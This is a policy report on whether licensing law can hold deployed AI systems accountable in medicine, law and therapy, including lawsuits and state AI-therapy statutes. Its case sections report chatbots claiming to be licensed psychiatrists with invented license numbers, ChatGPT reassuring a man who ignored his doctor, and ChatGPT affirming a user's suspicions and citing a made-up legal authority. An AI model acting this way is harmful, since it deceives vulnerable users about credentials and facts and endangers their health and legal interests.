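# Professional licensing as a model for holding deployed AI systems accountable

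## What does a professional license do, and why consider one for AI?

Professional licensing allows only people approved by a government to practice an occupation, and the government can withdraw that approval. In the United States, the states do most of the licensing, and physicians, nurses, lawyers and psychotherapists all need some form of license. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work, including interpreting test results, suggesting diagnoses and answering people's questions about their own illnesses or lawsuits. Some physicians and legal scholars have therefore proposed requiring licenses for these systems or the organizations behind them. The idea has gone furthest in American health care.

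### Licenses, certificates and registration

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes licensing, state certification and registration by what the law protects. A license is revocable permission from the state to do work that the law forbids to anyone without one, and it protects both the job title and the work. State certification protects only the title. Anyone may do the work, but only a certificate holder may use the word "certified", and someone who loses the certificate can keep working. Registration requires only that practitioners give the state their name, address and a description of their services before they start, and nobody checks whether they are competent.

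Job titles often obscure the difference between a license and a certification. A "certified nurse aide" in a nursing home effectively holds a license, because she can't do the job without the credential. A "board-certified" cardiologist has a private credential from a specialty body on top of a state license. The same confusion could easily arise with AI. If a state merely certified medical chatbots, uncertified ones could keep giving the same advice to the same people, as long as their makers didn't call them certified.

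### One physician's license

The rules for a licensed profession start with its practice act, the state statute that defines the profession's reserved activities and sets up control over them. New York's practice act for medicine, the State Education Department's *Article 131*, reserves diagnosing, treating, operating on or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury or physical condition. States have had clear authority to pass such laws since 1889, when the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's licensing of physicians in *Dent v. West Virginia*.

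*Practice of medicine and use of title "physician"* (2014), a section of New York law on the State Senate's site, allows only people with a license or other authorization to call themselves physicians, so a medical degree alone isn't enough. This kind of restriction is called title protection, and most states have a similar rule for doctors.

To get the license she must satisfy a licensing board, the state body that admits, investigates and disciplines members of the profession. *About Physician Licensure*, published by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards nationally, sets out what they require. She needs a medical school degree and must pass a national examination, taken in several parts over the course of her training. Many boards limit how often she can retake it. After graduating, she also needs at least one year of supervised work, or two or three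 in some states, usually in a hospital residency. Most boards give her only a limited training permit for this period. To judge her fitness to practice, the board then reviews her work history, any health condition that might make her unsafe, malpractice judgments and criminal convictions. If she wants to treat patients in New Jersey as well, even by video, she generally needs a second license, according to *Medical licensing requirements* (Garvey, 2026), written for the American Medical Association.

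A clinician's scope of practice is the set of tasks, patients and degree of independence that her license allows. Physicians have a wide scope because the state licenses them for medicine in general, so nothing in a psychiatrist's license forbids her to set a broken leg. In practice, most of the limits come from hospitals, which decide which procedures each doctor may perform on their premises. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have narrower scopes and often must work with or under a physician. According to a teaching text by the law professor Pope (2018), practicing outside one's scope is a crime, as is practicing without a license.

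Once she is in practice, courts and boards judge her conduct by the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law expects of her. A white paper from the surgical society SAGES, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, defines this in the usual way, as what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would do in similar circumstances. Courts have traditionally decided what that is by looking at what doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, moved away from custom. The institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes a test of "reasonable medical care", under which a jury can find that the customary practice was itself not good enough. Many courts still rely heavily on custom, which is hard to apply to an AI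 system because it has no settled customs of its own.

She renews the license every year or two, and nearly all states require proof of continuing education for renewal. The board can take the license away at any time before she retires.

### Three routes to accountability after harm

Suppose she relies on a dosing program, the program miscalculates, and a patient is badly hurt. Three proceedings could follow, each with a different purpose.

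The first runs through the board. The patient, a hospital, a colleague, a government agency or another state's board can start it with a complaint. The board investigates and holds a hearing on whether she violated the practice act. The FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists typical grounds, which include fraud, excessive prescribing, inadequate records and a felony conviction as well as bad treatment. Several of these don't require an injured patient, so a board can in principle act before anyone is harmed. The sanctions range from a reprimand or fine, through compulsory training, probation, restriction (she might lose the right to prescribe) and suspension, to revocation. This range doesn't show how often boards use the heavier sanctions. If she seems an immediate danger, the board can suspend her while it investigates. None of the listed sanctions compensates the patient.

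To get compensation, a patient has to sue. A malpractice suit is a negligence claim against a professional, and LSU Law Center's *Negligence* says the patient must prove that the physician owed a duty, that the care fell below the required standard, that this failure caused the injury, and what the injury is worth. A patient who succeeds receives that amount. A malpractice payment is weak evidence that the doctor did anything wrong, because her insurer may settle for its own reasons without consulting her. Licensing boards treat these payments as leads, and some open an investigation after a certain number of settlements.

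The third proceeding is against the company that made or sold the dosing program, rather than against her. In a product liability suit, the injured person must show a defect. A course outline from NYU Law (2014) summarizes the three kinds recognized in American law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the seller is liable for it even if the seller took every possible care. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third kind is an inadequate instruction or warning. The remedy is again money. This kind of suit appeals to claimants because strict liability gives them less to prove. *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* explains that the consumer must prove the product, the injury and the causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

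Whether AI output counts as a product is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not clarify the question further. Another firm, Anderson Kill, thinks the same kind of claim could apply to any AI system that makes consequential decisions. That may be right, but the court's distinction is a bad fit for professional work. When a medical chatbot tells someone to double a dose, the harm comes from the advice, which looks much more like expression than a defect in the app.

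The first two routes, board discipline and malpractice suits, still work as long as a physician stands between the software and the patient. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that boards regulate only license holders and have no power over tools. Boards do hold physicians answerable for how they use AI. Without a physician, the board has nobody to discipline. A malpractice suit would also be hard to win, because it depends on a professional having owed the patient a duty. That leaves product liability, which is the least certain of the three to apply to AI advice.

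### Why a license might fit better than product approval

Regulators already examine medical software before it goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some of it as a medical device in its own right, and *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools on that basis. Most of those tools do one narrow task. For example, a program that flags high-risk lung lesions has a single maker and a single task, so a regulator can test and approve it.

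This approach is harder to apply to generative models, which produce text and can take on almost any question. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a supply chain in which one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it, and third parties add plug-ins, so it is unclear which of them a regulator should hold responsible. The model's performance can also drift after release, so an approval given in March to one version for one use may be poor evidence of how well the tool patients are using in September works.

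Bressman and colleagues argue that licensing already deals with practitioners who, like AI, do many things, change over time and need closer supervision for some tasks than for others. Responding to the proposal in the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) add that these models work by probability and can make errors much like human ones, such as lapses of judgment. They call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" but are not fully persuaded. They think existing rules handle single-purpose tools well enough and some central testing before deployment would still be necessary. It is also not clear to them that a body like a medical board could acquire the expertise.

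Nebraska's code lists four conditions under which a license is the right form of regulation, which can help check whether licensing fits AI. The work must be able to seriously harm the public, its practitioners must be highly independent and hard to supervise, its scope must be clearly distinct from other regulated professions, and its tasks must not be mostly things that anyone may do. An AI system that advises patients with no clinician involved easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because a general-purpose model can answer questions about chest pain, a lease and a tax return in one conversation, so someone would have to draw a boundary that the technology lacks. The fourth is harder still, because people could get much of what a chatbot tells them about their health from a library book or a well-informed neighbor.

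One reply is that the library book is not tailored to the reader. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from the regulators' association CLEAR, summarizes an opinion piece that makes this point about law, medicine and finance. The piece argues that once a system assesses one person's circumstances and recommends what to do, the line between information and professional advice is hard to maintain. It would place the resulting duties (accuracy testing, record-keeping, liability for foreseeable harm) on the organizations that develop and deploy the system, and would not license the algorithm.

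The licensing discussed here applies to services that reach patients or clients. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a policy organization, is a typical example. It would create a new type of state-licensed health care provider for AI care. Proposals to license the training or release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are separate. They would apply before anyone has put the model to a particular professional use, and they are usually meant to prevent large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons, that a medical board could not help address.

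### Laws written for people

The first difficulty is that practice acts assume the practitioner is human. New York's act refers to a "person", which can legally include a company, but courts have often refused to read the word that broadly for the professions. In 1936 the California Courts of Appeal held that a corporation cannot practice dentistry, directly or indirectly, and that a dentist who helped one do so could lose his own license. A 1953 opinion of the Ohio Attorney General quotes a Kansas court's reason, that the dentist's relation to his patients "must be personal".

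The requirements of licensing, as well as its wording, assume that the license holder is a person. The degree, years of residency and criminal record check all require a personal history, and the sanctions assume someone who cares about being punished. A physician fears revocation because she has spent a decade qualifying, needs the license to earn a living and would be ashamed to lose it. A model has no income to lose, and its developer could in principle re-release a barred model under a new version number. A company has money and a reputation to lose, which is a reason to license the company, though proposals differ on whether the company, the system or a supervising clinician should hold the license.

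### If judgment is no longer scarce

A more radical doubt is whether a professional credential will continue to mean anything. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026), a computing researcher, thinks economists are out of date in their common view that AI lowers the cost of prediction and leaves human judgment scarce and valuable. A model that drafts a diagnosis or a legal brief produces competent-looking judgment at almost no cost per case. Licensing bodies certify people on the assumption that such judgment is rare, and everyone else relies on the link between competent-looking work and a competent author. AI weakens that link because the cost of producing plausible work falls faster than the cost of checking it.

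Lovén argues that although the law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe, a model may have done much of the diagnosis, and licensing rules provide no way to state what the physician is then vouching for when she signs. The limited number of license holders also keeps the price up as the cost of the work collapses, and somebody profits from the difference. (Whether licensing enriches its holders even without AI is an older dispute.) *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 opinion piece in JAMA with an investor among its authors, goes further and rejects the forecast that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

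The argument weakens a license's value as proof of competence more than its value as a way to assign responsibility. If good diagnostic reasoning becomes easy to get, an examination that certifies it in humans is worth less. But a license also settles in advance who answers for a mistake, and that remains just as necessary. Someone also still has to find out which competent-looking outputs are actually competent, and Lovén counts verification among the things that stay scarce, along with legitimacy and a traceable record of where a judgment came from. Lovén suggests keeping credentials but changing what they cover. One suggestion is a narrow credential for a particular AI-assisted workflow, and another would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output he or she signs. Aviation has a precedent for the narrow kind, since a pilot holds a certificate and, separately, a rating for a type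 of aircraft. Lovén writes that nobody has yet worked out systematically how to carry that over to medicine or law.

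## How do states already apply licensing law to chatbots and digital therapeutics?

So far, states have mostly used licensing law to keep AI systems out of the professions. No state appears to have created a license that an AI system could earn. Idaho and Iowa lawmakers introduced bills in 2026 based on the Cicero Institute's model, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them, according to *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a survey by the health-policy consultancy Manatt Health. Regulators and private plaintiffs have sued under practice acts that are much older than chatbots. Since 2025, roughly a dozen states have also passed statutes about AI therapists or AI "doctors".

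### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by other users. It has more than 20 million monthly users. An investigator for Pennsylvania's Department of State opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character named Emilie, whose description called it a doctor of psychiatry and the user its patient. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which the state medical board filed on May 1, 2026, gives the rest of the account.

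The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a medical education at Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a Pennsylvania license. The license number it gave, PS306189, isn't a valid number for a physician in the state. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

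The board is suing under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or claim authorization to practice it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way. A platform can therefore break the law without delivering any care, as the law firm Cooley (2026) points out. The board relies mainly on what Emilie claimed to be. It names the title "psychiatrist" and the false license number as violations, and says little about whether the talk of depression was itself medical practice. It also deals with the problem that a chatbot isn't a "person" by accusing the company of practicing medicine through its AI system.

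The board wants a court to order Character Technologies, the company behind the platform, to stop. Governor Shapiro's administration is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Neither order would award anyone money, but the board doesn't have to show that Emilie injured a patient. Under the act, a court must stop an unlicensed practitioner "unless and until he has been duly licensed". A human could get a license and return to practice, but Character Technologies can't take the national examination or complete a residency, so for it the order would be permanent.

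The company answers that its characters are fictional, that users create them for entertainment, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Another law firm, Dechert (2026), summarizes part of the argument this way: someone who knows a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good defense against a fraud claim, but it is weaker here because the board doesn't have to prove that a patient was deceived. Cooley warns that a disclaimer can even hurt a company by showing that it knew what the law required. The company may do better by stressing that a user created the character, although the company's model produced the license number. As of July, Manatt Health reported that no court had ruled on whether Character.AI broke the law.

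Emilie was not an isolated case. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, repeated the investigator's experiment for Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, on popular companion and role-playing services. Characters on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania license number when asked. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character with more than 37,000 listed connections, offered "12345". The Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and invented a number only after the reporter instructed it that it was a doctor. The test therefore shows how easily a user can get such a claim, but much less about how often users see one without asking. Kindroid explained that its model makes up a license number like any other detail that suits the role. That is probably accurate, but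 it is a weak defense if making the claim is itself the offense.

Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to have licenses. A win for Pennsylvania would therefore restrain role-playing sites but barely affect the best-known general-purpose models, even if those models assessed the same symptoms in the same way. To reach them, someone would have to argue that the advice itself is unlicensed practice.

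### Suits over the advice itself

David Rosenthal, a Washington man, is making that argument against OpenAI in a suit that alleges violations of California law. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, and that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) described the suit as recent in mid-October 2026, so it is a long way from a decision. A Florida pastor is also suing the company in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

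Suits for compensation are harder to win than Pennsylvania's suit. Rosenthal will probably have to show that the chatbot's advice caused his crisis, and OpenAI can reply that people often consult a chatbot about their mental health because they are already getting worse. Similarly, the pastor must show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT.

The most developed of these cases is about law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the insurer's account. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her attorney told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. The chatbot agreed, so she fired her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case. She eventually filed two lawsuits and more than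 60 documents, one of which cited an authority that ChatGPT made up.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) is suing OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for interference with the settlement, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. It wants a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois law, $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its central argument is that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending on October 9.

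Kalish thinks the unlicensed-practice claim would be easy if a friend had done what ChatGPT did. People may represent themselves in court without a license, but the exemption doesn't cover whoever helps them. Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because the company praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice and then describes it as a program that predicts words. These positions can be reconciled, since a book of legal forms also widens access to justice. If Nippon's account is right, OpenAI's bigger problem is that ChatGPT tailored its help closely to one woman, assessing letters from her own lawyer and then drafting her motion.

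Even a clear ruling might not settle much. A 1917 Illinois statute specifically forbids corporations to provide legal services, and Kalish calls it the obvious fit. Nippon relied instead on the older Attorney Act, which the legislature wrote for unlicensed individuals, so OpenAI could win this case and still face a claim under the 1917 law. A court might also decide that the Attorney Act wasn't meant to protect Nippon. In an 1841 case under the act, the Illinois Supreme Court explained the restriction as protecting the litigant from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Here the litigant is Dela Torre, and Nippon, the company suing OpenAI, is her opponent. The stakes are fairly high, since two studies Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

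### Illinois and Utah

State legislatures can avoid some of these puzzles by naming AI in the statute. Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in health care as of May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so most of the law has come from the states. Most of the state laws closest to licensing are about psychotherapy. Illinois and Utah both passed laws in 2025, with nearly opposite designs.

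Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) took effect on August 1, 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. A company therefore can't offer an AI therapist in Illinois, even if it discloses that the therapist is an AI.

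Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), regulates mental health chatbots on the assumption that they will be sold. It defines a "mental health chatbot" as a generative AI system that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI before a person first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask.

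The two laws also differ on what clinicians may do. In Illinois, a licensed therapist can use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. She can also use it for some other tasks, such as keeping therapy notes, if she takes full responsibility for the output. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first consent in writing. She may not let an AI make therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or, even under her supervision, have any therapeutic communication with a client. She must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Utah's act has no comparable list because its duties fall on the chatbot's supplier.

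Utah's rules on data and advertising are more detailed than Illinois's. A supplier generally can't sell or share a user's identifiable health information. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains that a supplier can't advertise products in a conversation without disclosing that it is doing so. The supplier also can't use what someone types to decide which advertisements to show, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself, according to a summary on the legal news service Mondaq. For example, someone who says she can't sleep shouldn't see an advertisement for sleeping pills as a result. Illinois, which doesn't expect to have chatbot companies, has confidentiality rules for therapy but no equivalent code for those companies.

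Utah's most unusual clause gives suppliers of mental health chatbots an affirmative defense, a set of facts that a defendant can prove to escape liability even if the accusation is true. The Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots* ties the defense to the state's general provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct by members of licensed occupations, which include the ban on practicing without a license. A supplier qualifies by writing and following a detailed policy, filing it with the state, and keeping records of how it developed the chatbot. The policy must describe how licensed mental health professionals took part in development, how the supplier tests and reviews the chatbot's performance, and how it prevents discriminatory treatment of users. The testing is supposed to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

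That last requirement is the closest any of these statutes comes to a standard of care for an AI system, but no examiner checks in advance whether a chatbot meets it. The arrangement is more like registration than licensing, though a company benefits from filing and following a good policy. If someone accuses the company of unlicensed practice, the company must prove that it followed the policy.

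Illinois treats an AI therapist as an unlicensed practitioner, while Utah treats it as a consumer product with special risks, and each state chose an enforcer to match. Illinois chose its Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which also licenses the state's therapists. The department can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances, according to a summary by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor (2025). Utah chose its Division of Consumer Protection, which can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation and go to court.

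Illinois protects people from untested chatbots, but it also excludes any that turn out to work and gives companies no way to prove that theirs do. Utah allows good products but relies heavily on companies' own paperwork. Utah has also made an individual agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, that gives the company regulatory flexibility in exchange for operating on agreed terms.

### What the other states restrict

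*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026. Some of these laws are much closer to bans than others.

Nevada's AB 406, enacted in 2025, is the law most similar to Illinois's. It prohibits companies from offering an AI system programmed to provide what would count as professional mental or behavioral health care if a human provided it. Companies also may not claim that a system can provide such care. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative work. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, higher than in Illinois.

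In 2026, Colorado and Maine adopted requirements for clinicians similar to those in Illinois. According to Manatt Health, both laws limit licensed professionals to administrative or supplementary uses of AI and make them responsible for its output. Neither state lets professionals delegate therapeutic decisions or conversations to AI. A separate Colorado law also prohibits public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by an AI system. This could matter more than a fine to a company that depends on reimbursement.

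Vermont prohibits organizations from offering mental health services to the public, with or without AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of a formally reviewed study. The exception for studies is worth having because a total ban would also stop anyone from finding out whether AI therapy works. Rhode Island's law looks milder. According to Manatt Health, it requires psychotherapy providers to explain their use of certain AI tools in writing and get consent when they record or transcribe a session.

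Tennessee restricts only how companies present their products. Under SB 1580, a developer or deployer may not advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. A company that sells the same conversations without making that claim doesn't break the rule. In licensing terms, this is title protection, which restricts who can claim a title but not who can do the work.

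Several other states have passed similar rules, some of them for medicine as a whole. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither their advertising nor their chatbots may use terms that suggest a licensed human is giving the care. The boards for the health professions enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. Pennsylvania is testing roughly the same theory in court, but California's legislature has already settled that it applies to AI companies. Colorado, Georgia and Idaho passed narrower rules in 2026 against chatbots that present themselves as mental health providers.

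Delaware's HB 191 is the most direct rejection of AI licensing so far. Cooley reports that it forbids a "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", to practice medicine, or to hold a license in medicine, nursing or a related profession. Cooley described the law as enacted in June, but a month later Manatt Health found no general ban on chatbots posing as licensed health care providers among the year's new laws. The two either classify Delaware's act differently or disagree about whether it was enacted.

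New York's Senate passed a bill, S7263A, on May 26, 2026, that would make operators liable when their chatbots act as licensed professionals. According to Dechert, operators could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, which is the defense Character.AI is relying on in Pennsylvania. An earlier version let injured users sue, but the amended bill leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The Assembly had not acted on the bill when Dechert wrote, and Manatt Health lists no such New York law among those enacted by July.

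California also considered a stricter bill on AI in therapy, which would require clinicians to inform patients and get consent before using AI to transcribe sessions or to screen and triage people. The bill was still pending in July. California is not on Ruder's November list, which suggests that it did not adopt an Illinois-style ban, although Ruder might not have listed the state for a consent rule alone.

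### Where digital therapeutics fit

A digital therapeutic is software intended to treat or manage a disorder, sometimes by prescription. A typical one might take someone with depression or insomnia through several weeks of lessons and exercises drawn from cognitive behavioral therapy. Many follow a fixed script, while newer ones can converse. Companies that want to sell them as treatments may need to submit evidence to the FDA and get its authorization. One might reasonably expect state therapy laws to accommodate authorized products.

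Illinois makes no exception for FDA-authorized digital therapeutics. Its ban covers offering therapy without a licensed professional, "including" through AI, so on a literal reading even a scripted program that claims to treat depression could fall within it. A prescription wouldn't clearly make the program legal, because a therapist may not let an AI communicate therapeutically with her client. Nevada's rule also depends on what a company has programmed an AI system to do, regardless of federal authorization. Manatt Health mentions no exception for authorized devices in the therapy laws of Colorado or Maine. That is a little surprising in Colorado, which exempted FDA-regulated devices from its general law on automated decisions in the same year.

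Vermont addresses digital therapeutics most directly. Its mental health professionals may use software that counts as a medical device if one of them prescribes or recommends it, it complies with federal health-privacy rules, and the professional reviews and approves the services. This keeps a licensed human responsible without requiring her to deliver every exercise. Utah's chatbot rules cover a generative product that converses like a therapist, whether or not the FDA has authorized it, but not a purely scripted one, such as a series of guided meditations. The title laws in Tennessee and California affect a digital therapeutic only if it presents itself as a professional.

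### One product in three states

Suppose a company has built an app that uses techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy in open-ended conversations with adults who have mild depression. The company has run trials, the FDA has authorized the app as a treatment, and no clinician takes part in the conversations.

In Utah the company can sell the app, but it has to follow the disclosure, data and advertising rules. It would also be wise to file a policy, to have a defense against a charge of unlicensed practice. In Illinois it can't offer the app to the public at all, and each violation could cost up to $10,000. Hiring a psychologist to assign the app to her own clients wouldn't help, because she may not delegate the conversations. Nevada's law has much the same effect, with penalties of up to $15,000.

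If the company removed every mention of depression and sold the same model as a "wellness" companion for everyday stress, it might no longer need FDA authorization, because the agency leaves many general wellness products alone. Illinois exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't claim to offer therapy, and Nevada has a similar exception for self-help products. A program that talks back may not count as "material" under the Illinois law, and the state's definition of therapy includes improving someone's mental health. Still, the company would have a respectable argument in both states. It would have a harder time in Utah, where the law also covers a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can help with a mental health condition, however the company labels it.

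The strict states therefore give companies a reason to drop the medical claim, and a company that drops it has much less reason to pay for trials. Illinois bans an app that has good evidence and an honest label but may allow a near-copy that has neither. Dropping the claim might not protect a company forever. Cooley advises platforms that regulators look at what a chatbot actually says to people, and Pennsylvania's investigator found Emilie on an entertainment site. But checking labels takes a state much less work than checking conversations, which requires an investigator to know which app to open.

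### The federal order against state AI laws

All of these state laws face some federal pressure. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It directed the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflict with the policy, the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026, and the White House to draft legislation for Congress that would override them. The order does not cancel any state law, which a president generally can't do alone.

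Seven months later, little of this had happened. Manatt Health reported in July that the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list. The Justice Department had acted in one case, joining a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A federal court suspended enforcement of that law on April 27, and in May the state replaced it with a much weaker one. The executive order probably helped bring about the suit. Its effect on the repeal is less clear, since Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024 and, two months before the order, had set up a group to rewrite it.

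States, including Colorado, kept passing laws on AI therapy and professional titles through the first half of 2026, and none of the federal action that Manatt Health describes was aimed at such laws. In June, two members of Congress released a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but would leave states free to regulate how people use the models, as therapy laws do.

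## What does FDA software guidance cover, and what does it leave to the states?

Under federal law, the FDA for the most part regulates medical products, and the states regulate the practice of medicine. A company generally needs the FDA's authorization to sell a device that carries real risk, and the agency grants it for a stated use. But the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main federal statute on medical products, doesn't let the agency interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on her own patient for another purpose. If she does so carelessly, her state's licensing board can discipline her.

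This division works well as long as the software and the clinician do different jobs. For example, a program marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and a radiologist decides whether it matters. When the program makes the decision itself, its output is also a diagnosis, and both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. The FDA has already authorized some software of this kind as a device, including IDx-DR in 2018, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. The division is much harder to apply to a system that could also adjust the patient's insulin and discuss her low mood.

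### The test for exempt decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One is clinical decision support, software that informs a clinician's decision, but only if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it is guidance and therefore not binding.

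The test starts with the software's input. An exempt program may not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements from a device that monitors the body. It may read a radiologist's written report but not the X-ray itself, and it may use a single blood glucose result but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

The software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and published studies. The FDA expects this information to come from sources the medical community accepts as reliable.

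The software must also make its recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA defines such a professional as a person licensed, registered or certified by a state or another governing body, so a federal exemption depends partly on state licensing. The software may give the professional a list of options, even a ranked one, but it may not replace or direct the professional's judgment.

Finally, the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA suggests that companies describe in plain language which patients the program is for, what data it uses, how they developed it and how well it performed in validation studies. The program should also show when information about a patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this part of the test because the clinician has no time to check the basis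 for its recommendation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

At a March town hall, which the FDA published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that software using a large language model may qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations. He didn't explain how that would work. A model can cite the right guideline without having relied on it, so a clinician who checks the citation would learn that the advice is defensible but not how the model arrived at it.

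### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the previous version, from 2022, thought the agency had added conditions that weren't in the statute. These critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee.

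The biggest change is for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks a specific directive fails the statutory test. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device law against it. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. If the program also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would enforce device law as usual.

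This policy, called enforcement discretion, is weaker than an exemption. The antibiotic program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change the policy without asking Congress. The company is also the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, a question on which doctors sometimes disagree.

The FDA also relaxed its treatment of urgency, which it now considers only when deciding whether a clinician can review the software's recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Deoras added that making a 24-hour prediction doesn't always disqualify a program.

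The agency made these changes without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA's website still listed the January version as final in September. That version gives companies more room to build tools for clinicians, but the FDA still considers software that makes medical recommendations to patients or their caregivers a device. The agency chooses not to enforce the rules against some of this software.

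### Wellness products

The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers this software and other products, as long as their makers intend them only for wellness and they pose little risk.

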